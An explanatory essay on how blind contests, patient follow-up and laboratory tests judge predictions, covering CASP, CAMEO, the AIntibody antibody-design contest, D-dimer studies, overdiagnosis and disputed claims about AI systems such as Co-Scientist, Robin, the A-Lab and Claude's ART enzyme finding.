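Since 2024, the selection of targets has also depended on what AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, can predict. CASP's call for targets gives a rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality structure for it. This is a sensible way to find out where the field is stuck, but it distorts comparisons. Suppose AlphaFold 3 and a rival each predict 80% of proteins correctly, and their failures are unrelated. On targets chosen because AlphaFold 3 failed, AlphaFold 3 gets none right and the rival gets 80%. CASP applies the rule much more loosely, but any selection of this kind puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage and makes raw scores from 2026 look worse than those from earlier rounds. Running an unchanged older program on each new set of targets helps show whether lower scores come from harder targets or weaker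 methods. The 2024 assessment compared teams with ColabFold, a free tool based on AlphaFold 2, and more groups beat it than in 2022.

#### Errors in the experimental structure

The structures used to score predictions in these contests are themselves measurements. X-ray crystallography requires molecules packed in a crystal, where a neighbour can press a flexible loop into a position it seldom takes in a living cell. A program that predicted the loop's usual position would then lose points. Small discrepancies matter less because GDT_TS gives full credit for any position within 1 Å of the measured one, but this also means the score can't distinguish between two predictions that are both closer than that. Once predictions differ from experiment about as much as two experiments on the same protein differ from each other, we learn little by ranking them by their distance from one experiment.

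Some proteins have no single correct structure because they move between several shapes. In part of its category for these proteins, CASP17 calculates what lower-resolution instruments should have recorded if the predicted set of shapes were correct, and compares that with what they did record. Quite different sets of shapes can produce similar readings, so agreement is weaker evidence for a prediction than a match with a high-resolution crystal structure.

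The experimental result may also depend on the prediction. Crystallographers often use a predicted structure to start interpreting their data. The data constrain the result, but an error in the prediction can remain where the data are ambiguous, and so become part of the structure that later serves as the answer.

#### Related structures

A predictor who has never seen a target's structure may have trained on a close relative. Proteins with a common ancestor usually fold in similar ways, so a program can score well by adapting a structure that is already in the PDB. That is a legitimate way to predict a protein, and often the best one, but success at it says little about proteins with no known relatives. CASP17 asked particularly for immune complexes and RNA structures unlike any already solved. RNA-Puzzles, a separate blind contest for RNA structures, has the same concern. In slides for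 a 2026 talk, Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, calls data leakage "a real AI-era risk" and puts targets with a known template in a different category from new ones. (Language models tested on past events face a more direct leak, since they may have read the answer itself.)

#### Money

CASP nearly ended in 2025. *CASP17?* (boboviz, 2025), a thread on the message board of the volunteer computing project Rosetta@home, quoted news reports that funding from the US National Institutes of Health had run out, a request to renew an $800,000 grant had gone unanswered, and emergency support from the University of California, Davis, was due to end on 8 August. At the end of July, the health news site STAT reported that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift of an undisclosed amount to support CASP for about twelve months.

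Google DeepMind, whose reputation in biology rested largely on CASP, was now helping to pay for it. DeepMind's John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with its then chief executive Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. CASP keeps its assessors separate from entrants, which limits what a donor could gain, and it seeks out AlphaFold 3's failures, which is unflattering to DeepMind. The more practical worry is continuity. DeepMind has since broken up its AlphaFold team, Scientific American reported, a move Moult called "not surprising". CASP is held every two years, and it can't measure progress over a decade if it has to find a new donor to keep it going before each round.

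### Testing every week

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) gets many more targets because the PDB releases the sequences of forthcoming structures a few days before the structures themselves. CAMEO sends those sequences to prediction servers before the structures come out, then scores the predictions automatically once they do. Torsten Schwede, one of CASP's organisers, presented CAMEO at the CASP meeting in December 2024.

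A server scored on ten proteins a week in CAMEO would accumulate 520 in a year, many times what a CASP round offers. Its developers would also learn within days whether a change had helped, and they could act on the result without spoiling the test, because the next week's proteins are new. But a few days is too little time for teams that study each protein, and no assessor examines odd cases by eye, as in CASP. The results also need sorting by difficulty. Laboratories often publish variants of proteins they have solved before, so an average over everything that reaches the PDB would mostly measure performance on easy cases. CAMEO is better for tracking a server from month to month, while CASP can ask laboratories for the kinds of structure that the field can't yet predict.

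### When the entry has to be made first

In CASP and CAMEO, entrants predict the structures of proteins that already exist. In a design contest, they invent molecules, and there is no outcome until someone makes a molecule and measures what it does. The answer can't leak before then, but every outcome requires laboratory work, as it does when researchers test hypotheses that AI systems propose.

AIntibody applied this design to antibodies against the part of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein that attaches to human cells. *Nature Biotechnology* published the full results in August 2026. The contest had three tasks, 29 participating organisations and 511 tested antibodies, according to Aureka (2026), the company that won the first task. In that task, the organisers gave entrants data from the first stage of a conventional laboratory effort to improve an existing antibody, but held back data from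 the second stage, in which the laboratory had combined the best mutations. Entrants had 14 days to propose up to ten antibodies each. The organisers then made all 165 proposed antibodies under the same conditions, measured how tightly they bound, and ran five further tests of properties that a usable drug needs, such as stability when heated.

Aureka reports that its best design had a dissociation constant of 94.7 picomolar, compared with 113 for the best antibody from the laboratory's second stage. The dissociation constant is the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. Both antibodies bind far more tightly than the starting antibody, by a factor of about 2,000 for Aureka's design, according to Aureka. It is reasonable to conclude that a computer design can match the result of laboratory work that Aureka says took three months.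 The evidence that it did better is weaker, because the two values differ by only 16% and each belongs to the best of many candidates, which probably owes some of its measured advantage to luck. Repeated measurements of both antibodies side by side could settle which binds more tightly. By Aureka's account, none of the other 24 organisations in that task matched the laboratory's best antibody, so the result is not representative of the field.

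Aureka argues that so much public data exists on this protein that a system can stand out only by learning general rules of binding. But the abundant data may equally have made the task easier, in which case a system that did well here could struggle with a protein that few people have studied. Testing the same systems on such a protein would distinguish between these two possibilities.

A larger contest of this type, the Yangtze River Cup, is under way in China. Jiang (2026), in *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动*, reported its launch on 24 September. The organisers will make and test at least 5,000 designs for free. Entrants design either nanobodies, which are about a tenth of the weight of ordinary antibodies, or small binding proteins unlike any in nature. The contest covers several targets, so it should give a better idea of which methods work beyond one familiar protein. However, the organisers will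 make only the designs that pass a standard screening process, so nobody will find out if the screening rejects a good one. Making and testing a random sample of the rejected designs would show how often that happens.

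## Following patients to check a diagnosis

Negative test results in medicine often go unchecked. A positive result usually leads to further tests, which show whether it was right, but after a negative result the patient usually goes home.

Doctors often can't give every patient the definitive test. When a PET scan (an image of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer) shows a bright spot in someone with cancer of the oesophagus, a surgeon can take a sample from that spot. If the scan shows nothing, there is no obvious place to take one (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). In other cases, the definitive test is possible but risky. Angiography, in which doctors inject dye and X-ray the blood vessels, can cause serious complications, so de Groot and colleagues consider it unethical to look for lung clots this way in patients who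 are unlikely to have them.

Researchers therefore follow these patients to see who falls ill. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study that follows children for a year if they are unlikely to have inflammatory bowel disease, because examining their bowels with an endoscope would be unethical. Follow-up can even detect disease that would have been too mild for an endoscopy to find at the start, if it gets worse during the year.

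### How long to wait

A diagnosis concerns disease present on the day of the test, but follow-up detects disease that surfaces later. The follow-up period must therefore be long enough for existing disease to appear and short enough to exclude most new disease.

Suppose 1,000 people test negative for a disease, but 20 of them have it. Doctors discover 12 of these cases within three months and 19 within twelve. About two of the other 980 people (0.2%) develop the disease each month, and doctors discover these new cases immediately.

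| Window | Existing cases found | New cases | Apparent misses | True misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 12 months | 19 | 24 | 43 | 20 |

If the test also correctly identified 80 people with the disease, its true detection rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The estimate is 80 out of 98, or 82%, with the three-month window and 80 out of 123, or 65%, with the twelve-month window. The three-month estimate is close to the true rate only because the eight existing cases that haven't surfaced are roughly offset by the six new ones.

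Researchers who continue into a second year can correct for the new cases. By then almost every case they find is new, so they can estimate that about two arise each month. Subtracting 24 new cases from the twelve-month total of 43 leaves 19, close to the true 20. The same correction at three months leaves only 12, because some of the cases present at the start haven't surfaced yet. The correction also assumes that new disease arises at a steady rate, which would be wrong for an infection that peaks in winter.

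The right length of follow-up varies greatly between diseases. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) gives around ten years as the minimum for checking whether an MRI scan correctly identified early multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord whose attacks may be years apart. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a review of such studies, in which average follow-up ranged from seven months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to underestimate specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. This is expected, since a patient with a correct positive scan counts as a false alarm until the disease becomes apparent. The shorter studies also tended to overestimate sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, perhaps because the patients who relapse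 soonest have the most visible damage. But ten years is long enough for treatment to prevent attacks, which makes some correct diagnoses look wrong.

### The D-dimer test

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, usually after breaking loose from a vein in the leg. It can cause breathlessness and chest pain, but so can many other conditions. Scanning everyone with these symptoms would expose many people to radiation for no benefit, so emergency doctors often start with a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment produced when the body breaks down clots. A low level makes a clot unlikely.

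*D-Dimer thresholds for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism based on a single question* (2025) tested a more permissive rule in 13 French emergency departments. If doctors didn't consider embolism the most likely diagnosis, they ruled it out at any D-dimer level below 1,000 nanograms per millilitre, twice the standard limit. For other patients they used a lower limit that rose with age. They ruled out embolism without a chest scan in 796 patients, and three months of follow-up found no clots in this group. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate was 0 to 0.46%.

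This is good evidence that the rule is safe. It is weaker evidence that none of the 796 patients had a clot on the day of the test, because follow-up counts only the clots that somebody finds. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability*, which used a 45-day window, acknowledges that a clot found during follow-up may have formed after the test, and that a patient whose clot nobody found counts as healthy. The researchers didn't have the resources to scan patients without symptoms.

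Some clots dissolve without treatment, so follow-up can miss them. *Short-term natural history of isolated gastrocnemius and soleal vein thrombosis* reports on 135 legs with untreated clots in the veins of the calf muscles. Within three months, 45.9% of the clots had disappeared, and only 3% had spread as far as the vein behind the knee. These percentages may not apply to clots in the lungs. But if 20 of the 796 patients in the French study had small clots that dissolved without causing symptoms, the French study would still have found no failures.

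#### Mixing two reference standards

Unseen clots distort the results more when researchers scan only the patients with a positive D-dimer test and follow the rest. Suppose 100 of the patients in a study have an embolism. The test detects 90 of them, and scans confirm all 90. Of the ten missed clots, follow-up finds five and the other five dissolve unnoticed. The measured sensitivity is then 90 out of 95, or about 95%, when the true figure is 90%.

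The diagnostic odds ratio, a common summary of accuracy, is affected even more. It is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}\times\text{true negatives}}{\text{false positives}\times\text{false negatives}}.$$

Here the true diagnostic odds ratio is $(90\times450)/(450\times10)=9$, but the study would report $(90\times455)/(450\times5)\approx18$. In two surveys of published studies cited by Reitsma and colleagues, diagnostic odds ratios were up to 2.2 times higher in studies that used different reference standards for different patients. Those studies may have had other faults too, so the choice of reference standard may not explain the whole difference.

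De Groot and colleagues reanalysed a study with this design, in which doctors tested for elbow fractures by asking patients to straighten the injured arm. The plan was to X-ray those who couldn't and telephone the others after seven to ten days, but 181 patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate how many fractures the phone calls had missed. They found that a negative test was correct less than 97% of the time, too low to rule out a fracture. Their calculation assumes that the 181 patients were typical of everyone who could straighten the arm. If doctors mostly X-rayed the ones who worried them, their figure makes the test look worse than it is.

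Choosing patients at random removes this doubt. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of cervical cancer in which a random subset of women with no visible abnormality underwent a closer examination, with biopsies at random locations. The results can be applied to everyone with a negative test, and researchers don't have to wait for disease to appear. But women who are probably healthy undergo an invasive procedure.

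### Interval cancers

Screening programmes test people without symptoms at regular intervals, so follow-up can naturally end at the next round. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a negative screening test and the next scheduled test, often because the patient has noticed a symptom. Some interval cancers were present at the screening test but missed, while others grew afterwards.

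When a tumour is found after a scan was read as clear, radiologists can look at the scan again to try to tell whether the tumour was missed or developed later. If they know where it turned up, though, they may see signs that no reasonable reader would have acted on. A fairer method is to mix the earlier scans with scans of people who stayed healthy and not tell the radiologists which are which. Even then, they can't distinguish a tumour that was too small to see from one that didn't exist yet.

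Counting interval cancers also leaves out some misses. A slow-growing tumour that a radiologist overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next round, when a second scan finds it. The programme then records a successful detection rather than a miss. If radiologists overlook 30 tumours and only ten cause symptoms before the next round, counting interval cancers would reveal at most ten of the misses.

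The number of interval cancers also depends on how often a programme screens. A programme that screens every three years will have more of them per round than one that screens every year, even if its radiologists are equally good, because cancers have more time to surface between screens. Trials of AI-assisted screening can avoid this problem by screening both groups at the same interval.

### Overdiagnosis

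Overdiagnosis is the detection of real disease that would never have caused the patient harm. It differs from a false positive because the reference standard confirms the disease. A pathologist may correctly identify cancer cells in a tumour that grows so slowly that the patient would have died of something else first.

Follow-up can't show whether a particular patient who received treatment was overdiagnosed. Suppose a surgeon removes a small tumour and the patient is well ten years later. The surgery may have prevented a fatal cancer, or the tumour may have been harmless. The patient's record looks the same in both cases, so a doctor who counts every healthy survivor as a success will include overdiagnosed patients.

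Researchers can estimate how often overdiagnosis happens by comparing screened and unscreened groups. Suppose they randomly assign 10,000 people to screening and 10,000 to no screening. When screening ends, doctors have diagnosed 120 cancers in the first group and 80 in the second. Some of the 40 extra cases are cancers that screening found earlier, so the researchers must wait for these to surface in the unscreened group. If the totals many years later are 300 and 280, about 20 of the screened group's diagnoses were probably overdiagnoses, though nobody can tell which 20. The estimate will be too low if many people in the second group get screened elsewhere, because some of them will be overdiagnosed too.

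The same concern applies to lung clots. Veeva's *Effect of a global simplified strategy on thromboembolic events*, the registry entry for the French D-dimer study, notes that doctors now order more CT scans without a clear benefit to patients, which may lead to overdiagnosis. A randomised trial that MDedge summarised gives some direct evidence. Doctors had judged 373 patients unlikely to have an embolism, and all had negative D-dimer tests. The researchers scanned the lungs of 186 and diagnosed embolism in three, and did no further tests on the other 187. If the groups were alike, about three people in the second group had similar, undetected findings. Yet after six months the frequency of clots was about the same in both groups.

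The clots on the scans may have been harmless, or the scans may have been wrong. But the trial was too small to rule out that such clots are dangerous. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from −3.0 to 1.6 percentage points, and three patients out of 186 is only 1.6%.

For some diseases, the immediate test and follow-up define the condition differently. De Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, where a pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in someone who would have recovered without surgery. They suggest that whether a patient recovers without treatment may be more relevant to doctors than the inflamed cells. Following untreated patients would show who recovers, but surgeons can't ethically withhold operations from everyone with suspected appendicitis. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each reference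 standard, so that readers can see which definition of the disease each figure is based on.

### Finding out what happened

Researchers learn about later illness by contacting patients or searching records. *Economic evaluation of a clinical protocol for diagnosing emergency patients* describes how researchers in the Australian state of Victoria thoroughly followed up patients whom doctors had judged to be at low risk of embolism and whose D-dimer tests were negative. The researchers checked the hospital's database and sent up to three questionnaires. If a patient didn't reply, they phoned up to five times, and if that also failed, they searched the state's register of deaths. If a patient never replied, the researchers could still miss a clot treated at another hospital or a death outside Victoria.

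Phone calls can reveal illness missing from the records, but some people are harder to reach than others. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* identified 177 clinical decision rules whose main outcome involved follow-up, and 70 of them relied at least partly on calls or visits. It warns that wealthier patients are more likely to receive follow-up. Patients who drop out may also differ in health from those who stay, and a larger sample doesn't fix the resulting bias.

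Registries depend less on patients' cooperation, but they contain only the diagnoses that doctors made and reported. They can also contain coding errors or fail to match someone who has changed their name. The original test can also affect who gets examined later. If a patient returns with breathlessness a month after a negative D-dimer test, that result may make the doctor less likely to order a scan. Without a scan, any clot stays out of the registry, and the test appears to have been right.

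#### Expert panels

When the records are ambiguous, researchers may ask a panel of doctors to decide on the diagnosis, a process called adjudication. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, a panel reviewed patients with chest pain after a year of follow-up. The panel didn't know the family doctor's first guess, but that guess had probably influenced which tests the doctor ordered, and therefore what evidence the panel saw.

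Reitsma and colleagues describe a study of MRI for multiple sclerosis in which the panel did see the MRI results. Withholding the results prevents the scan from being checked against a diagnosis based partly on it, but deprives the panel of useful evidence, which could lead to more wrong diagnoses. A panel could decide first without the scan and then again with it, and report how many diagnoses changed. If few changed, it matters little whether the panel sees the scan.

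#### Causes of death

Relias Media's *Search for a safe algorithm to exclude PE continues* describes an American embolism study that used medical examiners' records and the Social Security Death Index, a national list of deaths that doesn't give their causes. Death certificates do give a cause, but the doctor who fills one in often has no post-mortem to rely on, and a sudden death from embolism can look like a heart attack. Certificates can therefore miss embolisms and also report ones that didn't happen.

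The Victorian researchers decided in advance to count every death as an embolism unless a post-mortem ruled it out. This makes the test look less safe than it is, which is better than overlooking fatal mistakes. The same rule could have changed the conclusion of the French study, in which 16 people died during follow-up. If eight of them had been among the 796 patients without a scan, and none of the eight had had a post-mortem, the failure rate would have been 1%. The upper confidence limit would have been almost 2%, above the 1.85% the French researchers had set as their safety limit.

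## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by AI

A hypothesis about a drug or a material has no outcome until someone tests it in a laboratory. An AI system can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, so people choose which ones to test, and their choice affects what the results mean.

To interpret a reported success, a reader needs to know how many ideas the system generated, who picked the ones to test, what the laboratory measured, what control it used, what result it had decided in advance to count as a success, and whether another laboratory got the same result. Someone who announces that an AI has discovered a drug is making three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the experiment worked, that the idea was new, and that the idea came from the AI.

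### Choosing what to test

The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that succeed. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 drugs for a disease, experts pick ten to test, and five work. The hit rate is 50%, but we can infer little from it about the other 990. Perhaps 500 of the 1,000 would have worked and the experts chose no better than chance, or perhaps only 20 would have worked and the experts were very good at spotting them. The share of all 1,000 that would work is 50% in the first case and 2% in the second.

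Testing a random sample of the rejected drugs would tell the two cases apart. In a sample of 40, the laboratory should expect about 20 hits in the first case and fewer than one in the second.

A hit rate also needs a comparison arm, meaning ideas from another source put through the same test. Many drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish at a high enough dose. If four out of ten drugs taken at random from the same freezer also work, the AI's five hits are unimpressive. Even if only one of the ten random drugs works, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Comparing the AI's picks with random drugs tests whether the system beats chance, while comparing them with drugs that experts choose unaided tests whether it adds anything to what the experts already know.

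Google's Co-Scientist illustrates how much selection can happen before a test. It uses several copies of the language model Gemini, with different instructions, to generate, criticise and rewrite hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they showed oncologists the 30 top-ranked candidates. The oncologists chose five to test, and three inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells.

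The oncologists had favoured drugs that laboratory evidence already suggested would affect this leukaemia, so they and earlier researchers deserve some of the credit for the three hits out of five. The leukaemia tests also had no comparison group of drugs that the oncologists had chosen without the system. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which discusses how strongly researchers may word claims about AI, concludes that such results show only that the system produced candidates that "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings", where "in vitro" means in cells or tissue outside a living body.

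### What counts as a hit

One of the three successful drugs, binimetinib, stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But the basic idea of using it against leukaemia wasn't new, and an earlier trial had found limited benefit in patients. Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as part of a patient's first treatment. The trial doesn't rule that out, because its patients had relapsed or had not responded to other drugs.

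Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no previous laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, inhibited cell growth. The system had rated the idea as moderately novel. According to its own review, other researchers had explored the same target in this disease, but not with KIRA6.

The researchers tested KIRA6 on four leukaemia cell lines and, as a control, on TK6, a non-leukaemic blood cell line. A useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at doses that spare other cells. The table shows the concentration that halved growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

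| Cell line | Type | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control. KIRA6 passed if the criterion was that at least one leukaemia line should be much more sensitive than the control, but failed if most of them had to be, since two of the four were less sensitive than the control and a third was about equal. The researchers suggest that KG-1a may represent a type of leukaemia for which the drug is especially useful. But the best result out of four will usually look good, so they would need to test this explanation on other leukaemias of the same type.

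The two other drugs counted as failures because they had little effect on MOLM-13. KIRA6 had its weakest effect on those cells, so a laboratory that used only MOLM-13 might have missed it too.

The hit rate for the seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed also depends on the definition of success. The researchers tested each combination in two cell lines for synergy, meaning that the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Six of the seven were synergistic in at least one line, but only two were synergistic in both, so the hit rate is either 86% or 29%. Either figure is more trustworthy if the researchers chose the definition before they saw the results.

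Each of these measurements came from three independent experiments. Repeats within a study protect against a single careless run, but they may not reveal a contaminated cell line or a mistake in the protocol, so repetition by another laboratory is more convincing.

### When two analyses disagree

Robin, an AI system from FutureHouse, chose the type of experiment as well as the drugs to test. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms, and decided to look for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina engulf debris. It then proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs and judge which had the stronger case.

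The researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells engulfed fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eye. The researchers instead used beads that glow once a cell has taken them up, because the beads were available. This makes the experiment a less direct test of the hypothesis, since a drug could increase the uptake of beads without increasing the uptake of the debris that builds up in a patient's eye.

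One of the five, Y-27632, increased uptake. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use to treat glaucoma. According to Robin's analysis, cells treated with ripasudil engulfed 7.5 times as much as control cells given only the solvent. A human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75 times.

The instrument measures how brightly each cell glows, and the analyst decides which readings to exclude as debris, dead cells or clumps. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these choices vary between scientists and between runs of the AI. To address this, they can have Robin analyse the data ten times and look for a consensus, but this doesn't help if all ten runs make the same mistake. The two analyses agree that ripasudil increased uptake, so the experiment probably worked, but the size of the effect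 is uncertain by a factor of four. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by setting the exclusion rules in advance and not telling the analyst which samples received the drug.

*Nature* published the papers on Robin and Co-Scientist on the same day in May 2026. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that the published version includes validation in primary human cells, which come directly from a donor. Testing in these cells is closer to testing in the human eye, but Nature Asia noted that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

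#### The A-Lab's new materials

A much larger dispute arose over how to interpret results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory developed by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable or nearly so. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders.

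The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on how its atoms are arranged. Software compares the measured pattern with the patterns of compounds the powder might contain and finds the mixture that fits best. The target materials had no measured patterns, so the A-Lab used patterns simulated from their predicted structures.

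Similar structures can produce similar patterns. Suppose a calculation predicts a compound in which two metals occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. In the real powder, the metals may share those positions at random. The main peaks can be almost the same in both cases, and the regular arrangement adds only some weak peaks. Software that looks for the predicted compound may therefore report success when the powder is a disordered compound that chemists have known for years.

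Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the diffraction data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already-known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found that automated analysis of powder diffraction wasn't yet reliable.

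In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues withdrew part of the original claim and defended the rest. They said "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes, and reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 successes and found the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, and reviewers checked this analysis. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, although a summary line in one online copy still gives the original 41 out of 58.

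The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour. It doesn't fully settle whether the experiments worked, because the two sides use different standards. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered compound or a partially disordered version. That standard is reasonable for judging whether a robot can make a material of a given composition, but too lenient for judging whether the calculations predicted the right structure, because a powder can count as a success even if its atoms aren't arranged as predicted. The product didn't have to be pure either, and many of the 36 samples contained substantial by-products.

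The A-Lab's success rate also depends on whether targets or recipes are counted. It made 63% of its 57 targets, but only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced the intended compound. The first figure is more useful to someone who wants the material and can make repeated attempts, and the second to someone judging the quality of the recipes. Neither shows whether the software does better than a chemist, because no chemist attempted the same targets under the same limits.

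A similar dispute has since arisen over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials. According to the preprint *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), the compound Microsoft presented as a proof of concept was already in MatterGen's training data.

### Whether the idea was new, and whose it was

An experiment can show that a drug affects cells, but it can't show that the hypothesis was new. Checking for novelty requires a literature search, and even a thorough search misses unpublished work.

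Robin's proposal had close precedents. Other researchers had suggested drugs of the same class for the wet form of macular degeneration, and Robin's literature search included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps retinal cells engulf material. Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form because of that effect. If so, the AI contributed a new connection between published findings. People chose the disease and ran the experiments. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the researchers acknowledged that the idea wasn't a bold leap like one an AI had made in the board game Go. One of them, Andrew White, welcomed comments that it was "obvious in retrospect" as a sign that people believed it.

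Unpublished findings offer a cleaner test of whether the AI supplied an idea, as they do in a blind prediction contest. Gottweis and colleagues describe one involving stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers had discovered how one type reaches so many species, but had not published the result. They gave Co-Scientist minimal background and asked it to explain the spread. Within two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the right one, that the DNA makes use of the tails of different phages. (Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and they attach to their hosts with their tails.)

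The idea was correct and unpublished, though the researchers already had it. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can reach a correct explanation that isn't in print, but we can't tell from one question how often it does. Researchers who know the answer may also give it away through the details they include in the question. They could address both problems by using many questions, each written by a colleague who doesn't know the answer.

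#### The enzyme system found with Claude

In September 2026 a dispute began over whether an AI had made a discovery independently. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its language model, Claude, had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, has a distinctive stretch of DNA with regularly spaced repeats.

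Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They say the session records show that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly.

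The laboratory evidence shows that cells copy the repeats into RNA, a much narrower claim than the comparison with CRISPR might suggest. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic's team first looked at data from a 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that bacteria produced while a phage infected them. The repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found small RNAs. Neither result shows that the enzyme works, that it uses those RNAs, or that the system can edit genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but this remains a hypothesis.

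Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he said that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group used the same 2022 data to identify the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

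If Mestre's account is correct, some scientists already knew about ART but had not published it. Because two groups noticed the same pattern, it is less likely that either imagined it. But both relied on the 2022 data for the RNAs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate infection experiments would be.

It is harder to establish whether Claude found the system independently. The session records show what an agent did during the search, but a model that had learned about the repeats in training could have examined the same DNA and reported them in the same way. An outside audit of the training data could address this directly. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model found ART, that would show the drafts weren't necessary for the discovery. A failure would be ambiguous, because an older model may be less capable.

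Even if Anthropic is right about the training data, people chose the enzyme family, the database and the instruction to look for something interesting. These choices matter less than pointing out the repeats would have, but they limited the search to a promising area.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

Co-Scientist and Robin both rank hypotheses before anyone tests them. Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings the longer the system ran. But the system produced those ratings itself, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on an independent standard of truth. The ratings are useful only if higher-rated hypotheses do better when tested, and a laboratory can't find out whether they do if it tests only the highest-rated ones.

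Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared AI-generated and expert-written ideas for research on language models. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea on a topic the researcher had selected, without saying where the idea came from. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, reviewed the finished projects. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the same ideas before they were carried out.

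The average overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows.

| Source of the idea | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human experts | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

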